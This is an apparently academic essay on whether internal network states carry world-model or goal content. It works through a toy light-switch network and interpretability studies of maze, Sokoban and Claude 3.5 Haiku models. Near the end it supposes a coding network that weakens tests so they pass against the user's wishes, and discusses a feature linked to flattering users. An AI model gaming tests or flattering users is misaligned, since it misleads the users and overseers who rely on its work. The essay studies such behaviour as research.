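Suppose a small network operates a light switch. B is 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off. C is 1 if the user wants the light on and 0 if the user wants it off. B and C are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Unit M copies B and unit G copies C. Unit N computes the exclusive or (XOR) of M and G, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The network presses the switch when N is 1.

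Here the state is whether the light is on, and the act is whether the network presses the switch. M matches B every time, so it carries 1 bit about the state. It carries no information about the act, because the network presses only half the time when the light is on. N determines the act, but it carries no information about the state, because the network presses equally often with the light on and off. By the information test, M is indicative and N is imperative, which seems right.

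But once we know C, what the user wants, M also determines the act and N also determines the state, so each unit carries 1 bit about both. The same happens if C never varies in the data. If every user in the sample wants the light on, the network presses exactly when the light is off, and the test classifies both M and N as mixed. If 90 per cent of users want it on, M carries 1 bit about the state and about 0.53 about the act, while N carries about 0.53 about the state and 1 about the act. How the test classifies each unit therefore depends on which requests the researcher collected.

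Zollman's two equilibria have the same structure, except that C is which of the two receivers is responding instead of the user's wish. The signal sent to both receivers alike corresponds to M, and the one addressed to each separately corresponds to N. Anyone who knows which receiver got the signal can work out both the state and the act from it, so Zollman's distinction also depends on averaging over C. Half of Chen's game works this way too, since under one of the settings the right act depends on whether the fact and the context agree.

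G may be the most important unit to someone looking for the network's aims, because it determines whether the network will try to leave the light on or off. It carries 0 bits about whether the light is on and 0 bits about whether the network presses the switch. The information test misses G unless the researcher has already counted the user's wish as part of the state, in which case the test classifies G as a report of that wish.

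### The depth objection

Information theory imposes a limit on any process that runs in a chain. If each stage depends only on the one before, as in

input → U₁ → U₂ → output,

then U₂ can't carry more information about the input than U₁ does, and U₁ can't carry more about the output than U₂ does. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Later stages will tend to look imperative, whatever they do.

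Suppose that a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, passes along this chain and that each of the three steps flips it one time in ten. U₁ then carries about 0.53 bits about the input and 0.32 about the output, while U₂ carries 0.32 and 0.53. By this test, U₁ is mainly indicative and U₂ mainly imperative, although each only passes the bit on.

Martínez would probably accept this result. He describes cognitive processing as gradually bringing into focus what to do next, with states near the senses mostly indicative and states near behaviour mostly imperative. In his view, a state is imperative to the extent that it has lost sensory detail and gained information relevant to action. This may well be a useful description of a brain, where researchers often dispute the order of processing. In a transformer, we already know each component's layer from the design, so a test that measured only depth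 would add nothing.

Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, argue that pleasant and unpleasant feelings have imperative content because they carry much more information about behaviour than about the world, and because they occur closer to the production of behaviour than to the uptake of sensory information. In a chain, the second fact would largely explain the first, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

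The objection is weaker for single components, because they don't form a chain. The residual stream carries early results past later layers, so a copy of M can sit in the same layer as N. The copy carries 1 bit about the light and none about the act, while N carries 1 bit about the act and none about the light, so depth can't explain the difference between them. Researchers could compare each unit with others in its own layer. The stream as a whole, taken over all positions, does form a chain from one layer to the next. A gradual shift there from information about the text to information about the output therefore wouldn't be evidence of a change from describing to directing.

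Martínez discusses pain asymbolia, a condition that also separates the stages. People with it say they feel pain, yet they smile or laugh while doctors test them. He suggests the damage has removed the stage that combines information about a threat to the body with other information and issues a command to deal with the threat, while the earlier, informative stage still works. If he is right, the patients can still use the earlier state to tell doctors about their pain, though not to protect themselves. Having several uses is better evidence that a state is a report than merely coming early.

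### Which states and which acts

The information test needs lists of states and acts, which the network doesn't supply. For example, adding a printed record of whether the light is on would change the verdict on M if the analyst counted the record as an act. The verdict on N would change if the analyst counted the user's wish as part of the state.

| What counts as state and act | M about the state | M about the act | N about the state | N about the act |
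|---|---|---|---|---|
| State: the light. Act: the switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State: the light and the wish. Act: the switch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State: the light. Acts: the switch and the printed record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Treating the entire text that the network received as the state does not avoid the choice of states, because both measures then fail. A unit's value depends only on that text, so its information about the text equals the uncertainty of its own value, and its information about an act can never exceed that. If we compared the two amounts directly, no unit would ever be imperative. The fractional measure would make almost every unit with a noticeable link to the output imperative, because the text's uncertainty is so large that any one unit removes only a tiny fraction of it.

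The acts of a language model are also hard to specify. They could be the next token, the whole reply, or what a user or program does with the reply. A unit that keeps an answer in French may carry little information about whether the next token is a comma but much about the language of the reply.

A network may also divide information among its units in a way that no natural list fits. Chen's game has eight equilibria with a separate marker and body, but another sixteen strict equilibria work just as well. In one of these scrambled codes, the marker still tracks the setting, but the body's relation to the fact reverses whenever the setting changes. Among Chen's simulations that reached either kind of equilibrium, only about a third ended with a separate marker and body. The body carries 1 bit about the fact and about 0.19 bits about the act in the clean code, but 0 and 0.19 bits in the scrambled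 one. Comparing the two amounts would therefore classify the scrambled body as weakly imperative, although the receiver performs exactly the same acts under both codes.

### Correlation and use

If we add to the light-switch network a unit K that copies N but that no other component reads, K carries 1 bit about the act and none about the light. The information test therefore counts K as just as imperative as N, although deleting K would change nothing.

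Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object to any theory that relies on statistical dependence alone. One of their examples is the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that both insects set off a brain state in a predator 60 per cent of the time, and that 60 per cent of them are droneflies. When the brain state occurs, the insect is more likely to be a dronefly than a bee, but the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state means something like "bee". They add that content shouldn't change just because somebody kills some bees. The same objection applies to the light-switch example, where the verdict on M changed with the proportion of users who wanted the light on.

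Intervening on a unit avoids the part of the problem that concerns whether the network uses it. The researcher sets the unit to 0 and then to 1 on the same input, instead of waiting for it to take different values, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. How often the act changes shows whether the network uses the unit. The mutual information between a randomly set value and the act that follows measures how consistently a given value leads to the same act across contexts.

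| Unit | Bits about the act in ordinary data | Inputs on which resetting the unit changes the act | Bits about the act when set at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, copy of the light's state | 0 | All | 0 |
| G, copy of the user's wish | 0 | All | 0 |
| N, press or don't press | 1 | All | 1 |
| K, unread copy of N | 1 | None | 0 |

The averages for M are misleading, because M carries no information about the act on average but the network depends on it every time. N works like a command, since pressing follows whenever someone sets it to 1. In this form the test comes close to Lewis's idea of discretion, in which the act depends on what else the receiver takes into account after an indicative signal but not after an imperative one.

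Interventions on the input can test the sender's side in the same way. Switching the light always changes M in the same direction. It also always changes N, but the direction depends on what the user wants. Changing what the user wants changes N but not M.

If all the sampled users want the light on, setting M still leads to the same act every time, so M again looks like a command. The researcher can fix this by also varying what the users want, if she thinks to do so. If their wishes never varied in training either, nothing in training would have pushed the network to keep M and N distinct, and it would be fair to say that both units have indicative and imperative content.

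Interventions can still mislead by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use. They also don't establish a unit's function, because they don't show why training kept the unit.

### Which tests survive

Taken literally, the tests of Lewis and Huttegger fail for components, because heads and MLP blocks don't choose whether to deliberate. Read more loosely, they can be applied as the intervention test, which measures how much the act still depends on other information once the signal is in place. Chen's test can be applied in the same form, and it allows one activation to be a report in some contexts and a command in others. Zollman's test requires readers that share a list of acts, and such readers will be rare in a transformer.

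Martínez and Klein's comparison doesn't need a choosing party, separate payoffs or a training history. If the act is the whole network's output, nobody has to say which component is the receiver either. On ordinary data, the comparison is open to all the objections about depth, lists and use. Comparisons within a layer reduce the objections about depth, and interventions deal with those about use. The analyst still has to choose the lists and vary the right contexts.

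K has no functional content because nothing responds to it. Functional content does not measure depth. A shared loss does not prevent the test from being applied, but the test cannot classify anything as imperative.

Shea's account is the only one of these that separates M from G. Intervening on them doesn't, because resetting either one always changes the act, and which act follows depends on the other. They differ after the act, because when the network presses the switch, the light changes to match the wish, while the wish stays the same. M helps the network succeed by matching the light as it already is, and G helps by leading the network to make the light as the user wants it. G also matches a wish the user already has, so it describes the user as well as directing the network.

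N is less clear. It leads to the right act, but it also matches the condition that the light isn't as the user wants it, and that match explains the network's success just as well. Any state that reliably produces the right act will match at least the condition that the act is right. So Shea's test may classify N as a pushmi-pullyu signal, while the information test classifies it as a command. As with the pattern for failing tests, the answer also depends on what training rewarded. If training rewarded pressing the switch whenever N's condition held, and the light itself made no difference to the reward, the reason for giving G the content "make the light match" would no longer hold.

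## Sorting internal states into world-model and goal content

Distinguishing reports from commands is not enough to identify a network's goals, because a command to the next component need not be a goal. In the light-switch network, the command from unit N changes every time the light does, while unit G, which holds a copy of the user's wish, keeps its value as the light goes on and off.

### Commands and goals

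In satellite navigation, the destination the driver enters has goal content, the map and the car's position have world-model content, and an instruction such as "turn left" has imperative content. The device needs the destination, the map and the position to work out each instruction. If the driver misses a turn, the next instruction changes but the destination stays the same. When an S-inhibition head makes a name mover attend elsewhere, its message is like "turn left".

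A goal state should stay fixed while the actions it produces vary with circumstances, and it should combine with whatever the network represents about the world. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the principle that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. He applies the principle to AI systems in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70.

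A researcher can't identify the belief or the aim behind an act from the act alone, which is why resetting M and resetting G had the same effect on the switch. Telling M and G apart requires looking at what else each one affects or what makes each one change.

Psychologists face the same problem with animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes reward devaluation, a procedure in which an outcome stops being rewarding. For example, a rat that has learned to find water in a maze might discover that the water has moved. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, psychologists take that as evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going there, it probably has a habit.

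Abel and Ho also hold that goals can be combined with one another, and that this differs from combining the behaviour they produce. For example, a rat might want a big cheese straight ahead and a small one to the left on one day, and the big cheese and a small one to the right on another. Averaging the two routes takes it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, while combining the two goals gives a route that collects all three. The same contrast could help with networks. When a researcher adds two vectors to a network's activations, the vectors probably carried commands if the result is halfway between two acts, and goals if the network does both.

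Reinforcement learning usually specifies a goal by a reward, a number for each situation. Abel and Ho argue that these numbers are only the form of a goal, and that its meaning is the ranking of possible ways of behaving that they produce. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers but not the meaning. Some goals don't fit this form. Suppose a network controls the lights in two rooms and its goal is to make them match. Let a and b be the rewards for on and off in one room, and c and d the rewards for on and off in the other. The two matching arrangements then earn a + c and b + d, and the two mismatched ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs have the same total, so the matching arrangements can't both earn more than the mismatched ones. A researcher who searched only for states that score one room at a time would miss this goal.

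### The indirect-object signals

In the indirect-object circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads send the S-inhibition heads a message about the position of the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads send one to the name movers. To see what the earlier message carries, Wang and colleagues replaced it with output from sentences in which the repeated name was in a different position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by replacing the S-inhibition heads' output. Using output from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. The later heads evidently depend on the position and very little on the name.

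By Shea's test, both messages are at least partly descriptive, because the circuit succeeds when they match a position that the name has regardless of the messages. The result of the intervention test depends on the receiver. If the act is where a name mover attends, the S-inhibition signal works like a command, because the names in the sentence make no difference to the response. If the act is the name that the whole network produces, the signal alone does not determine the act. With randomly chosen names, an ideal version of the signal would carry 1 bit about the position to avoid and none about the name produced.

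Merullo and colleagues describe the S-inhibition signal as an instruction to inhibit either the first name or the second. Wang and colleagues describe the heads as sharing pointers, which sounds more like a report. Neither group classifies the signal as indicative or imperative. In a two-name sentence the report and the instruction always go together, as in Lewis's two-state game, so "pushmi-pullyu" seems the fairest label. Evidence from ordinary web text suggests an instruction, since Merullo and colleagues found the inhibition heads active there mainly where repetition would be wrong, for example at the commas of a list.

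Neither message is a goal, since each changes with the sentence and a name mover responds to it in the same way every time. In an experiment resembling devaluation, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. "Mary" was still the right answer, but the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the network ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An added sentence about John had no such effect. A circuit organised around naming the recipient could have used the meaning of the passage, but this one seems to rely heavily on avoiding whichever name is repeated, which usually gives the same answer. The network still got most of these sentences right, and Wang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover how.

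The backup heads reach the same outcome by another route when the name movers are missing, but this doesn't show that the circuit represents a goal. A building with two staircases also offers another way out when one is blocked, and nothing in the building represents getting out. The circuit's goal may exist only in the weights, as a result of training that rewarded the right name.

### The cheese channels

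In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) claimed to be the first to pinpoint goal representations inside a trained agent. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

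Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a prediction based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4 per cent. They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

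About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers saw that high numbers marked the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze and checked the network's most likely move at the point where the two routes part. If the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, that move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent.

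They also edited the numbers by hand. Setting a single number in one channel to 5.5 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. They measured this with the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to a target, so moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would score about 0.8. Across the squares of small mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

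Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations and say their edits used the network's "internal motivational API". But the evidence fits equally well if the channels only record where the cheese is and something else makes the network approach it, because a false record would also send the network to the wrong place. The network sometimes did not go to the edited spot, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese, so evidently something besides the channels affects whether it goes there.

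Whether the channels meet the conditions for a goal depends on what varies and on which part of the network reads them. Within one maze the cheese doesn't move, so the channels stay roughly fixed while the network turns left and right around the walls, as a destination would. From one maze to the next they change with the cheese, as a record of its location should. The layers that pick the next move may use the channels as a destination, while whatever weighs the cheese against the corner may use them as a fact about distance. "Pushmi-pullyu" again seems the best description, though this is an inference from the experiments that Mini and colleagues don't draw themselves.

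Devaluation would help separate world-model content from goal content. A researcher could briefly retrain the network in mazes where reaching the cheese loses points. If the same channels still marked the cheese and the network now used them to avoid it, they would carry world-model content. If the channels faded or marked something else that the network now approached, the case for goal content would be much stronger. The original training would not have separated the two, because the network needed the cheese's location only to reach it.

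The network's other aim, going to the top right, may not correspond to any activation that varies between mazes. The corner was a good target in every training maze, so the weights could have come to favour moves towards it without anything that switches the aim on or off. In that case, comparing activations from different mazes would never reveal the aim.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing agent

Two years later, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) listed the maze study among work on whether networks represent particular concepts. They investigated whether an agent plans. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting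 the results of its moves. It has three layers, runs three rounds of computation before each move, and keeps 32 numbers for every square in each layer.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from those numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers came from the agent's later moves. Probes that read the agent's internal numbers did far better than probes that read only the board, so the agent must have worked out much of this itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the agent appeared to drop routes that turned out to be blocked.

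They then changed the arrows in levels they had designed with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

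| Layer | Agent's own route, trained probe | Agent's own route, untrained probe | Route of a box, trained probe | Route of a box, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied widely, so the evidence for the first layer's box routes is weaker than the averages suggest. The other differences are large.

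Altering a pure forecast wouldn't have had these effects, just as changing a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. The agent's behaviour came to match the altered arrows, which is how directive content works. But the arrows also change to fit the board, as when the agent abandons a blocked route. Bush and colleagues say the plans both predict the long-term effects of actions and influence which actions the agent selects. This is close to Millikan's description of a pushmi-pullyu representation, though they don't use her term.

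However, the arrows are more like a plan than the agent's goal. In every successful intervention, the agent took a longer route, most of which it worked out itself, and still got the boxes onto the targets. Bush and colleagues didn't look for a state that represents this outcome, and there may not be one. Every training level had the same aim, so it could be built into the weights, as the maze network's preference for the corner may be.

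How to classify a single arrow probably depends on where it is. An arrow beside the agent is close to a command for the part of the network that picks the next move. An arrow on the far side of the board doesn't direct an immediate move, but the next round of computation can use it to extend or reject a route, which makes it more like a premise.

When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, it had 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probes' predictions became more accurate with each round. Bush and colleagues take this to mean that the plan improved. But it shows only that the plan came closer to what the agent later did, which would also happen if the agent settled on a bad plan. They also saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and the copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately tended to solve more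 extra puzzles when given time to wait. That suggests that the plans were useful, and training might have kept them for that reason.

### The planned rhyme

The best candidate for goal content in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, to write a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic reports that its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

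To trace what happened, the researchers built an easier-to-read approximation of the model that replaces its MLP blocks with 30 million "features". Most features are inactive on any given text, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. The researchers checked the approximation's predictions by altering the real model. They found that features for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the line break between the two lines, and that these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

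Suppressing the planned word "rabbit" at the line break changed the last word of the line to "habit" and changed the words leading up to it to suit. Steering at any other token had no effect. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. For example, a line about a box of books ended by comparing the pages to a hopping rabbit.

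This comes close to what a goal state should do. The ending stayed the same across poems, and the model used each poem's subject to choose words that led plausibly to it. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as working backwards from goal states. Their findings also call for caution, because they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

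A planned word can also be a means. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing "rabbit" made the line end in "habit", and suppressing the rhyming feature made it end in "jaguar". The model could still rhyme without "rabbit", so the word is a goal relative to "like a starving" but also a means of completing the rhyme.

Outside poems, the feature for "green" also activates wherever the word "green" appears in a text, even if it is misspelled. There it describes the text, whereas at the line break it helps to direct what the model writes. A researcher couldn't tell these uses apart by examining the feature alone, because they differ in where the feature is active and in what later parts of the model do with it. Whether the feature counts as world-model or goal content therefore depends heavily on the parts that read it.

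Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic. When the model completes a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, its features for "4 + 5" push it towards outputting "9", as they would if the sum were the whole problem. But other features respond to the unfinished multiplication, and the two sets together lead to 27. The same state therefore both prompts an answer and supplies an intermediate result, through different pathways.

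Language models pose a further difficulty because they learn by predicting text that other people wrote. Someone reading the first line of the couplet might guess that the next one will end in "rabbit", and the guess would help them predict the words in between. A state used this way is a forecast. When the model writes the line itself, the forecast helps produce the ending it describes.

The planned word stays fixed during the line, but that doesn't show whether the state is a forecast or an aim. Activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they couldn't change later even if the plan became useless. The answer depends on whether later positions keep using them. A researcher could force a few words into the second line that make "rabbit" an awkward ending. If the state is a forecast, the model should drop "rabbit" and end the line with whatever now fits, whereas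 a model aiming for "rabbit" should choose its remaining words to get back to it. Poets who aim for a rhyme also sometimes give it up, so the result would probably be a matter of degree.

### A goal or a belief about what is wanted

Language-model agents usually get their aims from a request, which is part of their input text. A state that matches what the user wants may therefore be a goal or only a belief about the user. The goal and the belief coincide as long as the network does what the user asks. Unit G in the light-switch network is ambiguous in the same way.

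To separate them, suppose the light-switch network serves two people, Ann and Ben, and a setting decides which of them is in charge. Unit W copies Ann's wish. Unit H copies the wish of whoever is in charge. M and N work as before, except that N now compares M with H. The network can also use W to answer the question "What does Ann want?"

| Unit | Does it change when the light changes? | Does it change when Ann's wish changes? | Does resetting it change the act? | Does resetting it change the answer about Ann? |
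|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, the light | Always | Never | Always | Never |
| W, Ann's wish | Never | Always | Only if Ann is in charge | Always |
| H, the wish that counts | Never | Only if Ann is in charge | Always | Never |
| N, press or don't press | Always | Only if Ann is in charge | Always | Never |

Each unit has a different row. W is a belief about what somebody wants, because the network still holds it, and reports it correctly, when Ann has no say. H is the goal, and it differs from the command N because it stays the same when the light changes. H could still be a belief about what the person in charge wants. Testing this requires cases where the network knows what that person wants and doesn't do it, such as a request that it refuses. A belief about the wish should be there whether the network refuses or complies, while a goal should be there only when it complies.

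Part of this pattern appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues had it complete the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas also weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, its completions weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features gave "Sacramento". The model evidently holds the fact about Dallas and the kind of answer required in separate features and combines them to get the answer, much as the light-switch network combines M and G. This doesn't show that the features for naming a capital are a goal, because they might only represent what kind of word comes next.

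For the network that writes software, the useful cases are those where making the tests pass wouldn't give the user what they want. Programmers sometimes write a test that they want to fail, to check that it catches a known error. If the pattern for failing tests still leads the network to edit the program, the pattern works as a command that suits most requests but not this one. If the network instead reports that the test failed as intended, the pattern is world-model content, and the aim must come from elsewhere. A network that aimed to get the tests to pass would look for another way if it couldn't edit the program, such as weakening the tests, even though the user wanted working software. If a researcher then found a state that stayed constant across these attempts, and removing it stopped all of them, that would be good evidence of a goal.

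### Whether the tests add to probing and steering

Everything known about these four cases comes from reading activations, often with probes, and from altering them, which researchers call steering or patching. Neither method required a theory of signals. According to Baker and colleagues, such methods can establish that an internal state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it is in a format later stages can use, and that the system does use it. A simple probe bears on the first three properties, and an intervention bears on the last. On a sceptical view, a label such as "world-model content" explains nothing further. This view is more plausible because the verdicts change with the reader, and in the maze even with the period of time considered.

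Chalmers considers a more general version of the objection, that a complete description of the algorithm would already predict everything a system does. He accepts that such a description will often predict better, but replies that it would be too complicated for people to follow, wouldn't explain why the system acted as it did, and would miss generalisations. This seems right about whole systems, though it doesn't show that every internal state needs a label.

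Probing and steering both leave open whether a state represents the world or a goal. Chalmers points out that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals, because training a probe requires examples with known answers, and nobody has independent information about a network's goals. Bush and colleagues got around this by using the agent's later behaviour as the answer, but a probe trained that way could be detecting a forecast of the behaviour rather than an intention. Steering shows that a state affects behaviour, but the maze network would have gone to the same square whether steering gave it a false belief about the cheese or a new destination.

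Chalmers makes the same point with an example from language models. Researchers found a feature that is active when a model flatters its user. The feature might be a concept of flattery, an aim of flattering, or only a tendency to flatter without any representation of flattery. Turning it up could produce more flattery in all three cases. Distinguishing these cases suggests experiments that a researcher might not otherwise think of doing. For example, if the usual compliments stop working, a model that aims to flatter should find other ways to please the user, while a model with only the tendency should keep paying the same compliments.

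Whether a state is world-model or goal content also affects what a developer should expect after removing it. Removing a belief about the cheese leaves the maze network's attraction to cheese in place, and the network seems to have other circuits that track the cheese. Removing a single planned word doesn't stop the line from rhyming. Removing a goal should change what the network does in many circumstances, including some the developer hasn't tested.

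Sender-receiver analysis deserves little of the credit for this way of sorting states. Devaluation comes from animal psychology, and the principle that links belief, desire and action doesn't mention senders or receivers. The analysis does require researchers to say which reader a verdict is about, which separates the two uses of the feature for "green". It also directs their attention to training, where the cheese was always in the top right, which explains why the maze network's record of the cheese and its attraction to the cheese are so hard to separate.
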